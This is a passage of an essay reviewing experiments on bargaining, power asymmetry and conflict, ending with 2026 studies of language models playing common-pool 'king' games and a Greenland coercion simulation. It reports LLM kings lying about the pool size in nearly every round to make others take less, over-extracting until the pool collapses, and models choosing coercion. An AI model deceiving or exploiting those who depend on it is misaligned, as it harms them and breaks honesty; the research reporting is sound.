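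Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) got a different result in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*. They had 288 students in Munich bargain over 549 points, with a new partner in each of 30 rounds. If the talks failed, both players bought effort, and each player's chance of winning was their share of the total effort bought. In nearly equal pairs, a unit of effort cost one player 4 points and the other 5. In unequal pairs, it cost one player 2 points and the other 7.

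The experiment also varied how the players bargained. In one version, the computer proposed a division that split the surplus equally, and a refusal by either player normally led to a fight. The proposal was 305 points to 244 in nearly equal pairs and 427 to 122 in unequal ones. In the other version, each player made a demand, and they fought if the demands totaled more than the prize. The table shows how often they fought.

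| | Nearly equal players | Very unequal players |
|---|---|---|
| The computer proposes a division | 34% | 36% |
| Each player names a demand | 27% | 53% |

A gap in strength barely changed the rate of fighting when the computer proposed the division, but doubled it when players had to find a division themselves. Nearly equal players could settle on an obvious number, half the prize. They demanded it two times in three, and 46 per cent of the pairs divided the prize that way. Half the prize is about 274 points, which is too little for a much stronger player who can expect 332 from a fight. Fewer than 1 per cent of the unequal pairs split the prize equally, and many made demands that clashed because they had no other obvious number to settle on.

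When unequal players agreed, the weaker one did surprisingly well, averaging 178 points to the stronger player's 312. The computer would have proposed 122 and 427. Fights brought the stronger player about 318 points and the weaker one only 3, so these deals gave the weaker side the entire surplus from avoiding a fight. The extra fighting mostly lowered the stronger player's earnings, but it also cancelled most of the weaker player's advantage. Over deals and fights together, the weaker player averaged about 85 points a round, compared with roughly 79 when the computer proposed the terms (assuming fights went equally badly for weaker players there).

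When the computer proposed terms to unequal pairs, the weaker player refused 33 per cent of the time and the stronger one 9 per cent. A weaker player who refused gave up 122 points for a fight worth almost nothing. Herbst and colleagues suggest that many people dislike being behind, and that a fight was the weaker player's only chance of finishing ahead. Biologists call something similar the "desperado effect", in which an animal that is always weaker may fight because it will always lose out if it gives way. In later rounds the weaker players' refusals fell to about 20 per cent, so some of these players may have been learning how much they lost by fighting.

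Herbst and colleagues also describe an experiment by Sieberg and others (2013), who found no clear relation between asymmetry and early agreement. Two players took turns making offers over a shrinking sum, and a lottery with known odds decided the outcome if they failed to agree. They failed about 30 per cent of the time in the first five rounds and 22 per cent in the last five, whether the odds were close or lopsided, although the standard theory predicts that they always agree. Players with better odds asked for more, but the difference was smaller than the theory predicts. A model in which people make more mistakes when less money depends on the choice reproduces much of this pattern without assuming that anyone cares about fairness.

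### Terms that match strength

The results of these experiments conflict less than they seem to, because the terms were set differently in each. Kimbrough and his co-authors offered players a fair coin flip no matter how strong either player was, so a stronger player gave up more by accepting it. The computer in Munich adjusted its proposal to the players' strength. In the alternating-offers game, the players could adjust the terms themselves.

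Further sessions in Munich tested this directly by changing the players' strength without changing the proposal:

- When a much stronger player got the offer meant for nearly equal pairs, 305 points, the rate of refusal rose from 9 to 45 per cent.
- When a slightly weaker player got the offer meant for very unequal pairs, 122 points, it rose from 30 to 62 per cent.

This fits Powell's argument about mismatches between power and holdings. A mismatch can also make equally strong players more likely to fight. Herbst and colleagues cite an experiment by Ke and others (2015) in which two such players won a contest as allies and then had to divide the winnings. They fought 24 per cent of the time when the split was equal and 55 per cent of the time when it was 70 to 30.

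Players can agree that terms should reflect strength and still disagree about what the terms should be. In another variant, the computer acted as a mediator and suggested a division, but the players still named their own demands. Unequal players fought 51 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent without a suggestion, so advice alone did little to prevent fights. Mediation prevented much more fighting when the players had to accept or reject the proposal as it stood.

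When players were nearly equal in strength, a proposal from the computer led to more fights than letting them name their own demands. People disagree about whether a small advantage should count, and either proposal leads to a fight if it offends one side. When the computer proposed 305 for the stronger player and 244 for the weaker, the weaker player refused 30 per cent of the time. When it proposed an equal split, the stronger player refused 35 per cent of the time. If players name their own demands, this disagreement causes a fight only when a stronger player who insists on more than half meets a weaker one who insists on half. By these figures, that would happen only about one time in ten. Players who named their own demands actually fought 27 per cent of the time, so clumsy or greedy demands must have caused many of the fights.

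Experiments also support the idea of tribute. Herbst and colleagues report that in work by Kimbrough and Sheremeta, players who could pay an opponent to avoid a contest did so, and that larger payments made fighting less likely.

### When winning once means winning later

In most of these games, the loser of a fight starts the next round in the same position as before. McBride and Skaperdas tested their argument that patience can lead to war when a victory is permanent. Their volunteers chose between a certain payoff from settling and a risky fight that permanently decided the contest. After each round, the game continued with a fixed probability. People fought more when the game was more likely to continue, and the difference was clearest in comparison with a one-round game. The experiment fixed what each side spent on arms, so it did not test whether people arm more heavily for a long rivalry.

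Repetition had the opposite effect on some groups in the experiment by Lacomba and colleagues, where players had to keep dealing with each other. Those groups learned to stop fighting.

Abbink (2019) describes a harsher game. In each round, two players could spend money on weapons, and whoever had more weapons could pay to strike the other. A strike destroyed almost all of the victim's ability to earn and all of their ability to strike back. A balance of power helped keep the peace. Trade that benefited both players also made a strike less likely, which is consistent with Salib and Goldstein's argument for trade between humans and AI systems, but it didn't necessarily stop the players from arming. Deterrence worked better when players couldn't see each other's stockpiles, perhaps because neither could be sure of having more weapons.

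Advantage can also build up more gradually. *Ruling the Roost* (2024) reports a contest for power in which six players competed for chickens. Under patronage, winning chickens made a player more likely to win them later. On average, the top player won almost half of the chickens and the bottom player won 2 per cent. Without patronage, the top player won 20 per cent and the bottom player 13 per cent, and a player who won a chicken was less likely to win the next ones. Even with patronage, the outcome was less unequal than theory predicted.

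### Kings who can take everything

In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Boyce and Bruner (2009) model people who divide their resources among growing corn, acquiring guns and contributing to common security. If everyone chooses at the same time, nobody contributes to security, because it protects other people's corn from them as well as their own corn from others. A king who can tax them can end the conflict, but he may then keep all the gains from peace. People can end it without a king if they commit resources to security before they acquire guns, but this works only when production is valuable enough relative to the size of the population.

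Boyce and Bruner use the California gold rush to illustrate the effect of group size. In 1848 there were at most 10,000 miners, and they protected one another's claims under rules they made at meetings. Another 40,000 people arrived in 1849. Each miner then had more reason to leave protection to others, and the system eventually broke down.

James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker put volunteers in the king's position in an experiment they published in 2011. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) describes it in detail. The 280 participants played once each, in groups of four. In one version, each group owned a pool of $120. Every $3 a player took from the pool earned that player $1, and every $3 left in it earned each of the four players 75 cents. Three players, the "peasants", could take up to $30 each. The fourth, the king, then saw what they had taken and could take as much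 of the rest as he liked.

The peasants took about $17 each on average, which left about $70. By taking all of it, a purely selfish king would have gained about $6 compared with leaving it, while each peasant would have lost nearly $18. The human kings took $18.16 on average, or about a quarter. (Borah describes the peasants as leaving $13.41 in the whole pool. That can't be right, because three peasants can take at most $90 between them, but the figures fit if each peasant left $13.41 of the $30 he or she could have taken.)

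In the other version, each person started with $30 and chose how much to put into a common fund. The stakes were the same and the king could still take the whole fund, but kings took only 63 cents on average. Kings were far less willing to take what others had contributed than to take from a pool that had belonged to everyone from the start. No court protected the contributions, so the difference came from the kings' own ideas about ownership. Each version had only 19 groups with a king, and a king had little to gain by being ruthless. Even so, this is the best evidence here that a prior claim can restrain someone who could ignore it.

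### Language models as bosses and kings

In a May 2026 study, Borah had eleven language models play the common-pool version of this game: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, o3, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok-4.1, Mistral-Large-3, Gemini-3.1-Flash, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B. Developers have since released considerably stronger models, so the results don't describe the current state of the art.

Four copies of the same model shared the pool for up to twelve rounds. Whatever they left doubled before the next round, up to the original $120, and the pool collapsed if they left less than $12. They could therefore take up to $60 a round indefinitely. There were four versions of the game:

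- All four agents had equal power and chose at the same time.
- A "boss" chose last, after seeing what the others had taken, but could take no more than $30.
- A king chose last and could take everything that was left.
- A king also announced the size of the pool to the peasants, and could lie about it.

Averaged over the eleven models, the share of runs that lasted all twelve rounds was 35 per cent lower with a boss than among equals, 73 per cent lower with a king and 87 per cent lower with a king who could lie. Equality of payoffs, measured on a scale based on the Gini coefficient (a standard measure of inequality), also fell by 4.3, 14.6 and 28.6 per cent respectively. For Grok-4.1, equality fell by 75 per cent when the king could lie.

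The models differed greatly. The table shows, for six of them, the average number of rounds the pool lasted and how much the king took in the first round of the third version.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie | King's first take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 12 | 8 | $17.40 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 12 | 3.8 | 2.8 | $25.80 |
| o3 | 12 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 | $12.60 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12 | 7.8 | 2 | 1.2 | $60.00 |
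| GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 4.4 | 1 | 1.2 | $72.60 |
| o4-mini | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | $28.80 |

Even a selfish king loses by emptying the pool. When GPT-4o played, the peasants took about $12 each in the first round and left $84. A king could take $24 of that every round without shrinking the pool and would earn $23 a round, whereas taking all $84 would earn him $28 once. Olson draws the same contrast between a bandit who stays and one who moves on, and GPT-4o's kings mostly behaved like the bandit who stays. In runs that lasted to the end, they took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last, when there were no future rounds to preserve the pool for.

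GPT-4o-mini's kings behaved like roving bandits and earned little as a result. All four agents together earned about $42 in the game with a king, while a single agent earned about $258 in the game among equals.

The models that failed could do the arithmetic. Borah tested six of them on separate questions about the game, and all six chose the sustainable plan over immediate plunder more than nine times in ten. GPT-4o-mini answered every question about sustainable amounts correctly. Evidently, a model can answer a question correctly and still not act on the answer when it plays the king.

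Borah attributes the collapses mainly to the dominant agent, but the weaker agents often contributed. When GPT-5 played, workers under a boss took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in 8 per cent of their choices, while peasants under a king did so in 64 per cent. With o3, the peasants exceeded their share more often than the king did. They may have been taking what they could before he did, which makes sense if they expected him to take everything. In that case, peasants who fear the king can ruin the pool even when he would have held back.

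Kings who could lie about the size of the pool nearly always did. In six of the models, they announced the wrong figure in 108 of 115 rounds, usually one that was too low, so that the peasants would take less. GPT-4o's kings misstated the pool in all 40 of their rounds, by $17 on average. People who read samples of these kings' reasoning found that it showed concern for the group half the time, compared with 90 per cent in the game with an honest king.

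Borah checked whether words like "king" and "peasant" had led the models to act out a familiar story. Replacing them with "Agent D" and "Agent A" made no real difference to how GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini behaved.

GPT-4o's kings took almost as much in the first round as the human kings did, but the humans played only once, so they couldn't benefit later from anything they left. The models had eleven more rounds to play, which gave them a strong selfish reason to take less, yet four of the six models in the table still took more than the humans. The study used only five runs for each model and version. Its peasants couldn't talk, punish the king or join forces, and the pool grew back without anyone's labour, so the king didn't need the peasants.

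### The Greenland game

In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, also published in May 2026, Adl and Williams had eight language models, including DeepSeek V3.2, simulate a real dispute over the United States' attempt to acquire Greenland from Denmark. The models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games. As with Borah's study, developers have since released stronger models.

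The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in only 1.9 per cent of the games, and only three of the eight models achieved this. DeepSeek V3.2 stood out for following a steady five-round plan that dealt only with Denmark. Real negotiations between the United States and Denmark were similar before Greenland gained home rule in 1979, and gave the island's people little say.

All eight models chose more aggressive actions when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility, and a peaceful settlement became about half as likely. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought aggression back down almost to its usual level, at least in English.

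Adl and Williams also estimated from the models' choices what each model seemed to value, such as material gain, fairness, respect for norms and keeping commitments. Models from Chinese developers differed systematically from Western ones in the weight they gave to power. But if a few sentences can change a model's behaviour this much, these estimates may describe the combination of model and prompt more than any settled preference. The models' training data probably also included a great deal about the real dispute. Adl and Williams did not have the budget to complete the full set of games.

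The human kings also behaved very differently depending on whether the money began as common property or as other people's contributions. Describing who has a claim to what seems to influence the behaviour of both people and language models, even when nobody enforces the claim. The effect on models is easier to reverse, because whoever writes the prompt can leave the claim out.

### Low stakes and borrowed strength

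Refusing cost people very little in these experiments, and the language models had no money at stake. In Munich, 50 points were worth 1 euro, and the researchers paid out only three of the 30 rounds, so a weak player who turned down 122 points to fight gave up about 24 cents on average. In the coin-flip experiment, the strong player's best choice was worth about 7 cents more than the alternative. With so little at stake, people may well be prouder or more careless than a farmer whose family needs the grain. The high rates of refusal are therefore weak evidence that the weaker side would resist if defeat meant ruin.

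The players' strength was also temporary. In the Munich experiment, a computer reassigned it every round, and Kimbrough and his co-authors swapped the roles halfway through. A player who accepted a poor deal could expect to be the strong one later, which probably made poor deals easier to accept. People who expect to stay weak might refuse more often, as the desperado effect suggests. People with a lasting advantage might also come to feel that they had earned it.

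The gaps in strength were also modest. In all three bargaining experiments, the weaker side, even at its weakest, had in theory about a one-in-five chance of winning a fight. A farmer facing a raider a hundred times as strong would have far less reason to risk one.
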